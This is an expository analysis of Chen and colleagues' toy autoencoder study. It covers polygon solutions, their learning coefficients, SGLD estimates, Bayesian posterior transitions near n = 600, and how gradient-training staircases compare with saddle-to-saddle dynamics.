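The 5-gon has three more free directions: the two coordinates of the sixth column and the sixth bias. The column can have any direction and any length up to about 0.24, because the weak signal it causes at the neighboring corners is suppressed by their bias of −0.282. The sixth bias can take any value negative enough to keep the sixth output at zero. This leaves 14 directions that raise the loss, so the coefficient is 14/2 = 7.

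At the 5⁺-gon these three directions are no longer free. The sixth column must be zero, and the sixth bias must equal 1/12 because any other constant gives a higher loss. Only the rotation remains free, so the coefficient is 17/2, the same as for the 6-gon, even though the 6-gon has a lower loss. Adding a corner does not always lower the loss. The 7-gon has both a lower loss and a lower coefficient than the 8-gon, with coefficients of 10 and 11.5 respectively.

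The plain k-gons with five to eight corners have the coefficient (3k − 1)/2. Each corner contributes two coordinates and a bias, and rotational symmetry removes one direction. Unrepresented features with negative biases add parameters to the network but do not change the coefficient.

Counting gives the right coefficient only at minimally singular points, where the excess loss can be written as a sum of squares of some of the local coordinates. The coefficient is then half the number of squares. At more degenerate points, such as the origin for the loss w₁²w₂⁴, counting gives too high a value. To check the 5⁺-gon, Chen and colleagues computed the matrix of second derivatives of the loss there. Its only zero eigenvalue corresponds to rotation, and all the others are positive.

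The exact values can also be used to check the SGLD estimator. Chen and colleagues estimated 7.7 for the 5-gon, 9.9 for the 5⁺-gon and 9.0 for the 6-gon, with standard deviations between 0.6 and 1.3 across chains. All three estimates are too high, by 0.5 to 1.4. The estimates for the 5⁺-gon and the 6-gon differ by 0.9 even though their exact coefficients are equal. This difference is more than half of the true gap of 1.5 between the 5-gon and the 6-gon.

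### The coefficient of the 4-gon

For networks with four or five features, Chen and colleagues list several possible values for the 4-gon.

| Features c | Solution | Learning coefficient as listed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4-gon | 4, 4.5, 5 or 5.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 4-gon | 4, 4.5, 5 or 5.5 | 0.06667 |
| 5 | 4⁺-gon | 5, 5.5, 6 or 6.5 | 0.05667 |
| 5 | 5-gon | 7 | 0.01583 |

The 4-gon is difficult to analyze because its neighboring corners are exactly at right angles and have zero bias. If the angle between two neighbors widens slightly, their dot product becomes negative and the ReLU removes the interference, so the loss stays the same. If the angle narrows, the dot product becomes positive and the loss rises with its square. The loss has zero gradient at the 4-gon, but its second derivatives depend on the direction of approach, so no single matrix of second derivatives describes this point.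 The usual theory assumes a smoother loss function.

For c = 4, Chen and colleagues therefore divide the neighborhood of the 4-gon into regions where a single smooth formula holds, and count the squares in each. The counts run from 8 to 11, which gives the four values from 4 to 5.5. For c = 5, they list the same values for the plain 4-gon in their table, although they say elsewhere that the exact coefficients of 4-gons are unknown when there are more than four features.

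The definition of the coefficient as a volume exponent still gives a single number. For c = 4 the network has 12 parameters and one rotational symmetry. In each of the remaining 11 directions the excess loss rises with the square of the distance, at a rate that depends on the direction. The excess loss therefore lies between two quadratic bowls in 11 dimensions. For both bowls, the volume of the region below ε is proportional to ε^(11/2), so the loss has the same exponent and the coefficient is 5.5, the largest value on the list.

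The smaller counts are misleading because a direction that seems to leave the loss unchanged within one region soon leads out of that region. Three of the four angles can widen without raising the loss, but the angles add up to 360 degrees, so the fourth must narrow. It can narrow only as far as a small negative bias can suppress the interference, and that bias itself raises the loss.

With more features, the same argument gives higher values than those in the table. A short vector for an unrepresented feature always lies within 90 degrees of at least one corner of the square, and the corners have no negative bias to suppress the signal, so the loss rises. Unlike at the 5-gon, then, the unused columns are not free. Chen and colleagues' description of the 4-gon for c = 6 agrees, listing only the two unused biases as variable. Together with the rotation, these make 3 free directions out of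 18, so the coefficient should be 15/2 = 7.5. For c = 5 it should be 13/2 = 6.5. The paper gives neither value for the plain 4-gon.

Chen and colleagues instead estimated the coefficients of the 4-gons for c = 6 by sampling. The table shows the variants without positive biases, next to the counts by region for c = 4.

| Dead corners | Loss, c = 6 | Counts by region, c = 4 | Estimated coefficient, c = 6 |
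|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 4 to 5.5 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 3 to 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.222 | 2 to 3.5 if adjacent, 2.5 to 4 if opposite | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.278 | 1 to 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.0 |

The estimates fall as the number of dead corners increases, which makes sense because a dead corner's length and bias can vary without changing its output. With four dead corners, small changes in the weights don't affect the loss, so the coefficient is exactly zero. Each positive bias raises the estimates by roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

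For the plain 4-gon, however, the estimate of 5.3 is well below 7.5. This may be partly because the sampling steps were small, which can lower an estimate. Chen and colleagues used a step size of 0.00001 for this group to stop chains from escaping to solutions with lower loss. That is a fifth of the step size for the 5-gon, with 10,000 steps in both cases.

The difference matters because the 5-gon has an exact coefficient of 7. By the estimate, the 4-gon is simpler than the 5-gon but less accurate, which is the tradeoff that the free energy formula describes. If c = 6, the 4-gon's coefficient would be 7.5, making it both more complex and less accurate than the 5-gon, and only the constant terms could favor it. If c = 5, the 4-gon would still be simpler but less accurate, though its coefficient would be only 0.5 lower.

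### Proved and conjectured parts of the catalog

Chen and colleagues show that, for five to eight features, the polygon using all of them is a critical point where only the rotation is free. Their proofs are partly numerical. They solve the two equations for length and bias with a computer algebra system and evaluate the matrix of second derivatives at the solution. A general theorem extends each polygon to networks with more features, where it is minimally singular. All of these plain k-gons are local minima because the excess loss is a sum of squares with positive coefficients.

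The results for positive biases are less complete. Chen and colleagues prove that a k-gon remains a critical point when any number of its unrepresented features have the bias 1/(2c). But they confirmed minimal singularity only for the 5⁺-gon with six features, so the other variants must be checked separately before counting can be applied to them. They also prove that the gradient is zero at the 4-gons and their variants with dead corners.

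Chen and colleagues conjecture that, beyond eight features, a regular polygon with c corners can be a critical point exactly when c is a multiple of 4. Plots of their equations showed a solution for every multiple of 4 from 8 to 204, and they found none for any other c from 9 to 203. For c = 12 there are two candidate solutions, with lengths of 1.03 and 1.25.

Chen and colleagues do not claim to have found every critical point. Some solutions in the catalog look irregular because free columns and dead corners can move without changing the loss. For example, a 5-gon with six features may have a short sixth vector, which can make a drawing of its columns hard to distinguish from a drawing of a new solution.

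## Which polygon the Bayesian posterior favors

For six features, the 6-gon has the lowest loss in the catalog, but the 5-gon has a lower learning coefficient. The free energy formula therefore predicts a posterior transition from the 5-gon to the 6-gon as n grows. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior directly to test this prediction at a few hundred samples.

### The sampling experiment

For each sample size n, Chen and colleagues drew n inputs and combined their likelihood with a standard normal prior on each of the network's 18 parameters. They sampled the resulting posterior with the No-U-Turn sampler, which treats the current parameters as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape whose height is the negative log posterior density. The sampler follows the ball until its path starts to double back, then picks a point on the path as the next sample. Unlike the SGLD chains used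 to estimate the learning coefficients, these chains are not pulled toward one solution, so they can move between polygons.

For each dataset, the researchers ran six chains from random starting points. Each chain ran for 5,000 iterations after a burn-in of 500. They kept every tenth iteration, which gave 3,000 posterior samples across the six chains. They repeated this with 10 datasets at each n and averaged the share of samples that belonged to each polygon.

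Each sample was assigned to a polygon by counting its positive biases and the corners of the smallest convex shape containing the tips of its six vectors. A sample with five corners was a 5-gon if it had no positive bias and a 5⁺-gon if it had one. A short sixth vector inside the pentagon doesn't affect the corner count, and it shouldn't, because that vector is free to move at the 5-gon.

However, an irregular shape with five corners would also count as a 5-gon, even if it lay far from the known solution. Chen and colleagues therefore checked the labels with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points on a plane so that similar points form clusters. They measured similarity by comparing the signs of the biases, and by comparing the vectors after rotating and renumbering them to match. They then inspected several samples from each cluster. They also checked that every chain visited each polygon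 the other chains had found.

The 5-gon held the most posterior mass until n was between 600 and 700, and the 6-gon held the most after that. Inspecting the clusters at n = 500 and n = 700 confirmed the change. The 5⁺-gon also appeared, but with much lower probability. The same researchers never saw a switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon in gradient training.

### Recomputing the critical sample size

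The prediction uses three differences between the 6-gon and the 5-gon. The loss changes by 0.04819 − 0.06874 = −0.02055, the coefficient by 8.5 − 7 = 1.5, and the constant by 6.37767 − 3.62417 = 2.7535. The two free energies are equal when

0.02055 · n = 1.5 · log n + 2.7535,

which gives n = 601. According to the same formula, the 5-gon has about six times the mass of the 6-gon at n = 500, and the 6-gon has about six times the mass of the 5-gon at n = 700.

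The formula also explains why the 5⁺-gon never has the most posterior mass. It has the same coefficient as the 6-gon but shorter vectors, so it has more mass than the 6-gon up to about n = 200. At that point, the simpler 5-gon still has far more mass than either. The 5⁺-gon would not have more mass than the 5-gon until about n = 1,600, long after the 6-gon has more than both.

Omitting the constant lowers the predicted critical sample size from 601 to about 445. The table shows this and three other changes to the calculation.

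| Change to the calculation | Predicted critical sample size |
|---|---|
| None | 601 |
| Constant gap set to zero | 445 |
| Coefficient gap of 1.3, from the SGLD estimates | 531 |
| Prior with standard deviation 2 | 485 |
| Prior with standard deviation 0.5 | 1,043 |

Replacing the exact coefficients with Chen and colleagues' estimates of 7.7 and 9.0 changes the result only moderately, because both estimates are too high and the errors partly cancel. The prior has a larger effect. Doubling its standard deviation divides the constant gap by four, and halving it multiplies the gap by four. Sampling with several priors would therefore test the formula well, but the published experiment uses only the standard normal prior.

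### What the constant leaves out

Chen and colleagues say the constant terms are not well understood and assume the prior contributes the most. They therefore set the constant to the prior's contribution alone, half the squared length of the parameter vector. The constant is 6.38 for the 6-gon, which has six vectors of length 1.32 and six biases of −0.62. It is 3.62 for the 5-gon, which has five vectors of length 1.17 and five biases of −0.28.

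The value for the 5-gon is a lower bound, because the calculation sets its free sixth vector and sixth bias to zero, and any other values make the parameter vector longer. Integrating the prior over all values that leave the loss unchanged raises the 5-gon's constant by about 1.5. This correction alone lowers the predicted critical sample size from 601 to about 520.

The shape of the loss also contributes a constant. In a direction where the loss is quadratic with curvature h, the exact integral adds ½ · log(nh/2π) to the free energy, but the formula keeps only ½ · log n. The 6-gon has three more of these directions than the 5-gon, so the omitted 2π lowers its free energy by (3/2) · log 2π, or 2.76, relative to the 5-gon's. This almost cancels the 2.75 that the prior adds. The curvatures also affect the free energy, but Chen and colleagues' constant doesn't include them.

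Constant terms have a visible effect because the sample sizes are small. At n = 601, the complexity difference of 1.5 · log n is only 9.6, so a constant of 2 or 3 is a substantial fraction of it. Increasing the difference between the constants by 1 moves the critical sample size by about 55. *Programs as Singularities* (2025), which applies the free energy formula to the search for programs that fit data, also notes that constant terms can compete with the terms in n and log n.

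### Variation between datasets

The prediction also uses the population loss, but the posterior depends on the actual n inputs. The 5-gon makes large errors only when its missing feature is active, so its loss on a dataset depends on how often that happens and how large the feature's values are. From the loss formula, the difference in loss between a 5-gon and the 6-gon on a single input has a standard deviation of about 0.17. Over 601 inputs, the total difference varies by about 4 between datasets, which is enough to move the switch by more than 200 samples in either direction. Averaging 10 datasets reduces the shift to roughly 75 samples, which is comparable to the width of the reported range.

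The 5-gon also has an advantage because any of the six features can be the missing one. In a given dataset, some feature will be active less often than the others or have smaller values. A 5-gon that leaves out this feature has a lower loss on that dataset than its population loss. By a rough calculation, this lowers its free energy by about 4 at n = 600, which would delay the switch by another 200 samples or more.

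The samples at n = 1,000 suggest these effects are real. With the population loss, the formula gives the 6-gon about 1,700 times the mass of the 5-gon, so we would expect fewer than two 5-gons among 3,000 samples. In the run Chen and colleagues show, the 6-gon dominates, but the 5-gons still form a visible cluster and a few 5⁺-gons appear. Variation between datasets could explain this, although imprecise constants could also contribute.

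The sampling supports the predicted order and the approximate sample size. But the close match between the predicted 601 samples and the observed range is weaker evidence than it looks, because several omitted terms are large enough to move the prediction by 100 samples or more, not all in the same direction.

### A missing factor of one half

The prediction of 601 also uses the full squared error as the loss (0.06874 and 0.04819), but the Gaussian model that Chen and colleagues state requires half the squared error.

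The factor matters because it changes how strongly each sample counts. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) gives a version of the free energy formula with an inverse temperature β, in which each solution is scored by

nL + (λ/β) · log n.

Using half the squared error is the same as setting β = 1/2, which doubles the weight of the learning coefficient relative to the loss. The loss gap in the original equation becomes 0.010275, which raises the predicted critical sample size from 601 to about 1,320, or from 445 to about 1,010 without the constant.

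According to the paper, the sampler used the product of the model's probabilities over the n inputs. Taken literally, this includes the factor of 1/2, but the description alone doesn't establish whether the code included it. If the code used the full squared error, the model would be Gaussian with a noise variance of 1/2 instead of 1. Both models are valid, but the comparison is fair only if the theoretical and sampled curves use the same one.

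The observed range of 600 to 700 is much closer to 601, the prediction for the full squared error, than to 1,320, the prediction for half of it, but both predictions assume that the published constant gap of 2.75 is accurate. A switch at n = 650 would require a gap of 3.6 with the full squared error or −3.0 with half of it. The published gap is closer to 3.6, but the two corrections calculated above, 2.76 for the factor of 2π and 1.5 for the 5-gon's free parameters, lower it to −1.5. With that value, the predicted critical sample size is about 360 for the full squared error and 840 for half of it, and the observed range lies between them.

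Both still ignore the curvatures and the variation between datasets, so neither is a proper prediction, but they show that the agreement at 601 isn't enough to identify the likelihood. Rerunning the sampler with the factor stated explicitly would identify it, and calculating the curvatures would make the comparison more precise.

Later studies of the same network don't resolve the discrepancy. Neubauer and Assis extended the experiments to inputs with several active features and say they first reproduced the original results, but they document only training runs. Lakkapragada also studied training and didn't sample the posterior.

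### Networks with four and five features

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with four and five features. With four, the 4-gon reconstructs every input exactly, and no 3-gon does. They therefore predicted that the 4-gon would dominate at every n, and it did at all the sample sizes they tested. This helps confirm that the sampler and the classification work when there is a clear answer, but it tests the tradeoff between loss and complexity less strongly because the favored polygon never changed. Zero loss guarantees dominance only for large n, since in principle a simpler solution with a higher loss could still dominate at very small n.

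With five features, the sampled posterior moved from the 4-gon to the 5-gon as the sample size grew, as predicted. The two solutions differ by 0.05084 in loss and by 1.624 in the constant term from the prior, but the learning coefficient of the 4-gon is uncertain. The paper lists values from 4 to 5.5, while counting the directions that raise the loss gives 6.5. The predicted critical sample size depends on the difference between this coefficient and the 5-gon's, which is 7, so it varies widely with the value used.

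| Coefficient of the 4-gon | Coefficient gap | Critical sample size, full squared error | Critical sample size, half squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 383 | 862 |
| 4.5 | 2.5 | 315 | 710 |
| 5 | 2 | 249 | 562 |
| 5.5 | 1.5 | 186 | 420 |
| 6.5 | 0.5 | 74 | 164 |

The predicted sample size varies by a factor of two across the values listed in the paper, and by a factor of five if 6.5 is included. The experiment therefore confirms that the posterior switches from the 4-gon to the 5-gon, but it is a weak test of whether the formula predicts the right sample size. Inferring the 4-gon's coefficient from an observed switch would first require settling the constant and the factor of 1/2.

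The prediction for the 4⁺-gon is more robust. Its loss is 0.01 lower than the plain 4-gon's, and each of its listed coefficients is 1 higher. By the formula with the full squared error, it would overtake the 4-gon only at about n = 650. The 5-gon takes the lead by n = 383 at the latest, so the 4⁺-gon should never dominate, and in the samples it did not. If the posterior ranked solutions by loss alone, the 4⁺-gon would rank above the 4-gon.

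The researchers had to adapt the classification for four and five features. All the biases of the 4-gon are exactly zero, so a small disturbance makes some of them positive, and counting positive biases would put many ordinary 4-gons in the wrong group. For four features, they classified samples by the number of corners alone. For five, they labeled a sample a 4⁺-gon if it had four corners and every positive bias belonged to a vector shorter than 0.5.

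### Sample sizes where the comparison breaks down

For six features, Chen and colleagues advise against relying on the comparison below n = 400. With so little data, the posterior spreads out, and more samples lie far from any known solution. Some are near the boundary between two regions, where a small change in one vector can change the number of corners. Others have the right number of corners but don't resemble the polygon they are assigned to. Variants of the 4-gon with dead corners also begin to hold a noticeable share of the posterior mass, and the classification has no separate groups for them.

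The theoretical curves are uncertain in this range too, because they use an estimated coefficient for the 4-gon. The 5-gon overtakes the 4-gon at about n = 260 with the estimate of 5.3, but is ahead from about n = 10 with the value of 7.5 obtained by counting directions. So if the two sets of curves disagreed at n = 200, we couldn't tell whether the cause was the formula, the coefficient or the classification.

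The catalog may also be incomplete, and a missing solution with a low loss could change which polygon should dominate. Neubauer and Assis report a hexagon with vectors of length √2 and biases of −1 that isn't in the catalog. Zhongtian Chen, the first author of the original paper, told them that he and his coauthors left it out because the loss isn't smooth there. This hexagon is the best solution for Neubauer and Assis's data, in which an active feature always has the value 1. But in the original experiment, an active feature takes any value between 0 and 1, and the hexagon's loss is 0.083. That is higher than the losses of both the 5-gon and the 6-gon in the catalog, so leaving it out doesn't undermine the result.

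At large n, the sampler fails because the posterior concentrates tightly around each solution and the chains can no longer cross between them. *Review and Prospect* warns that when the posterior jumps from one region to another as n grows, it becomes hard to tell whether learning is working properly. Comparing the chains reveals the problem in the toy autoencoder. At n = 4,000, most chains started in the 5⁺-gon after burn-in and rarely left, and only one of these found the 6-gon. The share of 6-gons in the samples therefore depended mostly on how many chains started there. The formula with the full squared error gives the 6-gon about e⁵² times the mass of the 5⁺-gon at this sample size, so a working sampler would almost never return a 5⁺-gon.

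## Gradient training in the toy autoencoder

With six features and 1,000 samples, most of the posterior mass lies on the 6-gon. When Chen and colleagues trained the network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on datasets of that size, the runs stopped at polygons from the same catalog.

### Two sets of training runs

For the first set, Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 training inputs and 5,000 test inputs. They started each run at a 4-gon, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01 added to the parameters. They chose this start so that the runs would soon reach high-loss plateaus, where transitions are easier to observe. Each run used a batch size of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005, and made 4,500 passes through the data (225,000 steps).

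The paper counts a move between two critical points as one transition only if the run does not pass near a third in between. It plots eight runs with transitions. One is the main example, and the paper describes the other seven as all the runs with a transition among 30 random seeds. At least 22 of the 30 seeds therefore produced no transition, although the settings and the number of samples were the same.

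The second set has 400 runs of 5,000 passes each, again on 1,000 training inputs. These runs started from random samples of the posterior at n = 100, which is much more spread out than the neighborhood of a 4-gon. The wider spread matters because a run that starts next to a catalogued solution may stop at one only because of where it began. The 400 runs also spent most of their time on plateaus at the catalog's loss values, so the polygons seem to organize training in this network.

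The second set can also be roughly compared with Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner that went from 100 samples to 1,000 would move most of its posterior mass to the 6-gon. The training runs started from weights typical of 100 samples and then used 1,000, but Chen and colleagues did not observe a switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon. They say the switch may still occur with a low probability per step.

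### The observed transitions

Across both experiments, Chen and colleagues list four chains of transitions:

- 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁻
- 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻
- 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ → 4
- 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ → 5 → 5⁺

As before, each plus marks an unrepresented feature with a positive bias, and each minus marks a dead corner. The main example follows the last chain up to the 5-gon, and three of the other plotted runs also go from the 4⁺-gon to the 5-gon. None of the eight plotted runs goes from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon, so that step presumably comes from the 400 runs.

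Each of the six steps between 4-gon variants removes one plus and one minus and lowers the loss by 0.0486. In each step, a feature whose output was a constant 1/12 gains a vector that replaces a dead corner, so the network represents one more feature. In the step from the 4⁺-gon to the 5-gon, the feature with the positive bias becomes a fifth corner instead. Only the last step adds no corner. It gives the sixth feature a constant output and lowers the loss by just 0.0069.

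The loss formula shows why a run leaves the variants with dead corners. In a variant with one plus and one minus, if the dead corner's vector is short, the feature with the positive bias outputs a small false signal whenever another feature is active. If its vector grows toward the vacant corner, its dot product with the opposite corner becomes negative, which reduces the false signal. Its output also begins to follow its true value. No live corner lies in that direction, so the growth adds no new interference. The loss therefore falls from the start, and gradient descent can leave the plateau without crossing a loss barrier.

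### Falling loss and rising estimates

During training, Chen and colleagues estimated the learning coefficient every 30 passes. They ran 500 steps of SGLD on the full dataset, with a step size of 0.001 and a pull of γ = 1, and smoothed the curve over six successive estimates. In every plotted transition, the loss drops and the estimated coefficient jumps. They call the two curves "opposing staircases" and describe training as a move from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones.

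However, these settings gave negative estimates for the most degenerate 4-gons, such as the 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻-gon. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the step size, which lets the sampling chain fall to a solution with lower loss. With 1,000 samples, the estimator multiplies the average change in loss by about 145, so a chain that falls by 0.0486 to the next plateau contributes −7. The researchers kept the same settings throughout because they could not predict which solutions a run would visit.

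These errors affect the shape of the staircase. The loss can fall further in a chain that starts on a high plateau than in one that starts on a low plateau, so escaping chains would make the estimate rise as the loss falls even if the true coefficients were equal. Part of the jump in the estimate may therefore come from the drop in loss. The negative values can't be read as complexities.

Chen and colleagues therefore also estimated the coefficient at each catalogued solution separately, with 5,000 samples, γ = 0.1 and 10,000 steps. They used step sizes 20 to 2,000 times smaller than in the training runs. They ran ten chains per solution and discarded any with more than 5 percent of samples below the starting point's loss. The negative values disappeared, and the estimates still mostly rose as the loss fell.

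This is better evidence, but the step size was smallest for the solutions with the highest loss, and small steps can lower an estimate. It is also unclear what an estimate means after the chains with falling loss are discarded. If a solution has a direction in which the loss falls immediately, a chain that moves that way is working correctly, and the volume definition of the learning coefficient does not apply at that point. The exact coefficients are more reliable, but they cover only the solutions with the highest and lowest losses.

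### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues propose that the training transitions of neural networks have Bayesian antecedents, which are posterior transitions between the same two solutions, in the same direction, at some sample size. The hypothesis does not require every posterior transition to occur in training, so the absence of a switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon during training is compatible with it.

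The required posterior transition can also be minor. Two solutions only need to swap places in the ranking by posterior mass, even if a third has far more mass than both.

This makes the hypothesis easy to satisfy. A training transition lowers the loss, so if it also raises the learning coefficient, the free energy formula normally gives a critical sample size. The hypothesis can fail mainly when a transition lowers both the loss and the coefficient. A test should therefore check the sign of the change in the coefficient, and then whether the predicted sample size is large enough for the formula to apply.

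The table does this for all eight steps. Chen and colleagues give the critical sample size of 380. The others come from solving their equation with their losses, coefficients and constants. These calculations use the full squared error, as theirs do.

| Training step | Loss before and after | Rise in the coefficient | Critical sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻ | 0.271 → 0.222 | 0.07 (estimated) | 14 |
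| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ | 0.264 → 0.215 | 0.20 (estimated) | 23 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ | 0.208 → 0.160 | 0.80 (estimated) | 82 |
| 4⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁻ | 0.215 → 0.167 | 0.90 (estimated) | 94 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ | 0.153 → 0.104 | 1.66 (estimated) | 190 |
| 4⁺⁻ → 4 | 0.160 → 0.111 | 1.90 (estimated) | 222 |
| 4⁺ → 5 | 0.104 → 0.069 | 2 (see below) | 380 |
| 5 → 5⁺ | 0.069 → 0.062 | 1.5 (exact) | 1,600 |

Chen and colleagues call the first two cases inconclusive. The estimates rise by only 0.07 and 0.20, while their standard deviations across chains are 0.76 to 1.00. The prior alone would produce a swap at about n = 10, because the new corner makes the parameter vector longer. The formula is not very informative about the real posterior at such sample sizes.

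They consider the other six cases supported. The next two are also weak, though, because their rises of 0.80 and 0.90 are about as large as the variation between chains, and their critical sample sizes are below 100. Only the last row has a critical sample size above n = 400, where the comparison with the sampled posterior becomes reliable.

Within each chain, the predicted sample sizes increase in the order that training takes the steps. In the last chain, for example, they are 190, 380 and 1,600. This order is not guaranteed. The steps between 4-gon variants all lower the loss equally and change the constant equally, so their order depends entirely on the estimated coefficients.

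### The step from the 4⁺-gon to the 5-gon

This is the most common step in the plotted runs, and Chen and colleagues work out its antecedent. Using a loss difference of 0.03543, a coefficient difference of 2 and a constant difference of 1.62, they find a critical sample size of about 380. Omitting the constant difference lowers this to about 327. Keeping it but using half the squared error, as their Gaussian model requires, would give about 850.

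The coefficient difference of 2 roughly matches the difference between the two estimates, 7.7 for the 5-gon and 5.8 for the 4⁺-gon. But the 5-gon's exact coefficient is 7. Using 7 with the 4⁺-gon's estimate reduces the difference to 1.24 and the critical sample size to about 240.

The estimate for the 4⁺-gon is the larger problem. For the plain 4-gon with six features, half the number of directions that raise the loss was 7.5, compared with an estimate of 5.3. The same calculation for the 4⁺-gon gives 8, because 16 of its 18 parameter directions raise the loss. Only the rotation and the one remaining negative bias leave it unchanged.

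If this count is right, the step to the 5-gon lowers both the loss and the coefficient, which falls from 8 to 7. The 5-gon would then have more posterior mass at every sample size above about 4, so the step would have no meaningful antecedent. This step is the most common transition in training, and it would be a counterexample to the hypothesis. The rise in the estimated coefficient during the step would be an error of the sampler.

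Longer sampling chains at the 4⁺-gon could help settle this. The posterior could also help, since the two coefficients imply very different ratios of 4⁺-gons to 5-gons at sample sizes between 100 and 400, but the classification of samples is unreliable in that range.

### Training time and sample size

The step from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon is easier to interpret because both solutions have exact learning coefficients. The formula gives a critical sample size of about 1,600, but the training set had only 1,000 inputs, and at that size the formula gives the 5-gon about 30 times the posterior mass of the 5⁺-gon. The omitted constants could move the critical sample size below 1,000, but 5-gons also outnumber 5⁺-gons in the posterior sampling run that Chen and colleagues show at n = 1,000. So training moved from the 5-gon to a solution with less posterior mass.

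This is consistent with the antecedent hypothesis, which only requires a swap at some sample size, but it contradicts a simple reading in which each stage of training corresponds to the solution that the posterior favors for the training set.

That reading still fails if n is taken to be the number of examples processed. At 20 examples per step, a run has processed more than 601 examples after 31 steps, so the 6-gon would be favored almost from the beginning. By the end, the run has processed 4.5 million examples, of which only 1,000 are distinct.

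The geometry of the loss explains the step better. When the sixth vector of a 5-gon stays at zero and the sixth bias rises from a negative value, the loss is constant until the bias reaches zero, then falls until the bias reaches 1/12, where the solution is the 5⁺-gon. This path has no barrier. At the 5⁺-gon, however, every direction except rotation raises the loss, so the loss of a run there has to rise before the run can reach the 6-gon.

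Whether a run takes this path depends on the values of its sixth vector and bias. Well inside the flat region, the sixth output is zero for every input, and the corners' negative biases keep the sixth vector from affecting the other outputs. No training example then produces a gradient for these three parameters, so they stay fixed however much data is used. A run can leave only if it arrives near the edge of the region, where the sixth output is still active for some inputs.

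SGLD, which is used to sample from the posterior, adds noise to every weight, so its chains wander through flat regions. The noise in SGD comes from differences between training examples, and it vanishes wherever every example has a zero gradient. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* finds that a Langevin process is pulled toward more singular parts of a set of equally good solutions, and that the pull becomes very strong near them. We can't assume that SGD is pulled the same way in a flat region of the toy autoencoder.

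*Almost Bayesian* (2025) also points out that earlier attempts to connect SGD with Bayesian sampling modeled SGD near a minimum as a random walk in a quadratic bowl. This model does not describe the degenerate minima of neural networks. The 5-gon, with its three unused parameters, is a simple example of such a minimum.

### Saddle-to-saddle dynamics

An older explanation of such staircases, developed for deep linear networks, doesn't need a posterior. Under some conditions, all the local minima of these networks are global, and every other critical point is a saddle with a direction of steady descent. Training can then pass near a series of saddles, each with a lower loss and fewer downhill directions than the last, until it reaches a minimum. Arthur Jacot and colleagues named this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics in 2021.

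A small example shows how it works. Suppose a network has to learn two numbers, 4 and 1, and represents each as a product ab of two weights. The loss for a target s is ½(s − ab)². At a = b = 0 the gradient is zero, but the loss falls if both weights grow together, so this point is a saddle. If both weights start equal and small, the product u = ab follows

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Each product u grows slowly at first because it is small, and it grows faster if its target is larger. Starting from u = 0.001, the first product reaches half its target at time 1.0 and the second at time 3.5. The total loss starts at 8.5, drops to a plateau at 0.5, and then falls to zero. The network first uses one component and then two, so its complexity rises as its loss falls.

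In this calculation, the timing of the two drops depends on the starting point and not on the number of samples. With a starting point 100 times smaller, the drops come at about 1.6 and 5.8.

The toy autoencoder resembles this example. Chen and colleagues note that without its ReLU, and with features of different importance, training it amounts to finding principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. That problem has one global minimum, apart from symmetries, and a hierarchy of saddles with decreasing loss. With the ReLU, the variants with dead corners can still have directions in which the loss falls immediately. Each step adds a represented feature, just as each step of the linear network adds a component.

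Nonlinear networks can behave in the same way. Chen and colleagues cite 2023 work by Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues in which, under certain restrictions on the data, SGD moves from saddle to saddle and learns increasingly complex functions. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) mentions saddle-to-saddle dynamics as a proposed mechanism for simplicity bias across network architectures. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) studies the first escape from a saddle in ReLU networks.

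The explanation fits some steps in the autoencoder better than others. The plain 5-gon is a local minimum with a flat region around it, and runs that leave it for the 5⁺-gon go over the edge of that region rather than leaving a saddle. An account of training in this network has to include both kinds of exit.

Chen and colleagues see the two explanations as compatible and suggest that the free energy formula could provide a theoretical basis for the idea, common in work on linear networks, that training adds complexity only when necessary. Murfet went further in his interview with Filan, saying that the posterior's movement through regions of increasing complexity is exactly what happens in deep linear networks. He also said that the staged learning of these networks is not rigorously established, and that extending it to neural networks in general is a big leap.

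The order of the stages doesn't distinguish between them. In the example with two numbers, learning the target s lowers the loss by ½s², so if both components add the same complexity, the posterior also comes to include the larger one first as n grows.

The timing of the transitions can distinguish the saddle explanation from the alternatives, because only the saddle explanation makes timing depend on the starting weights and the learning rate when the number of samples is fixed. The 30 seeds give a first indication, since all runs used 1,000 samples, yet some made two transitions and most made none. This variation must come from the starting noise, the order of the batches or the particular inputs drawn, and only the inputs affect the posterior.

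A more direct test would keep one dataset and change the size of the initial weights or the optimizer. In their extension of the original experiments, Neubauer and Assis tracked the loss and the estimated coefficient from both random and optimal starting weights, over a wide range of sparsities. A run from the optimal weights has no lower plateau to reach, so any rise in its estimated coefficient must have a cause other than a transition to lower loss.

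### Do free energy differences predict waiting times?

Lakkapragada's rule makes the logarithm of the waiting time a linear function of the free energy difference. When he tested it, he found a weak fit for modular addition and no clear result for the toy autoencoder.

He trained 60 toy autoencoders for 4,500 iterations each and estimated the learning coefficient at 100 checkpoints with 400-step SGLD chains. To find transitions, he smoothed the training loss over about 10 steps and looked for segments that accounted for at least 10 percent of the run's total drop in loss. He then plotted the logarithm of the time between consecutive transitions against the change in free energy.

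The fitted line sloped upward, the opposite of what he had found in his modular addition networks. When he used a simpler detection method that did not smooth the loss, the line sloped downward. The waiting times also fell into three clusters, which he thinks may come from the detection method or the network's small size.

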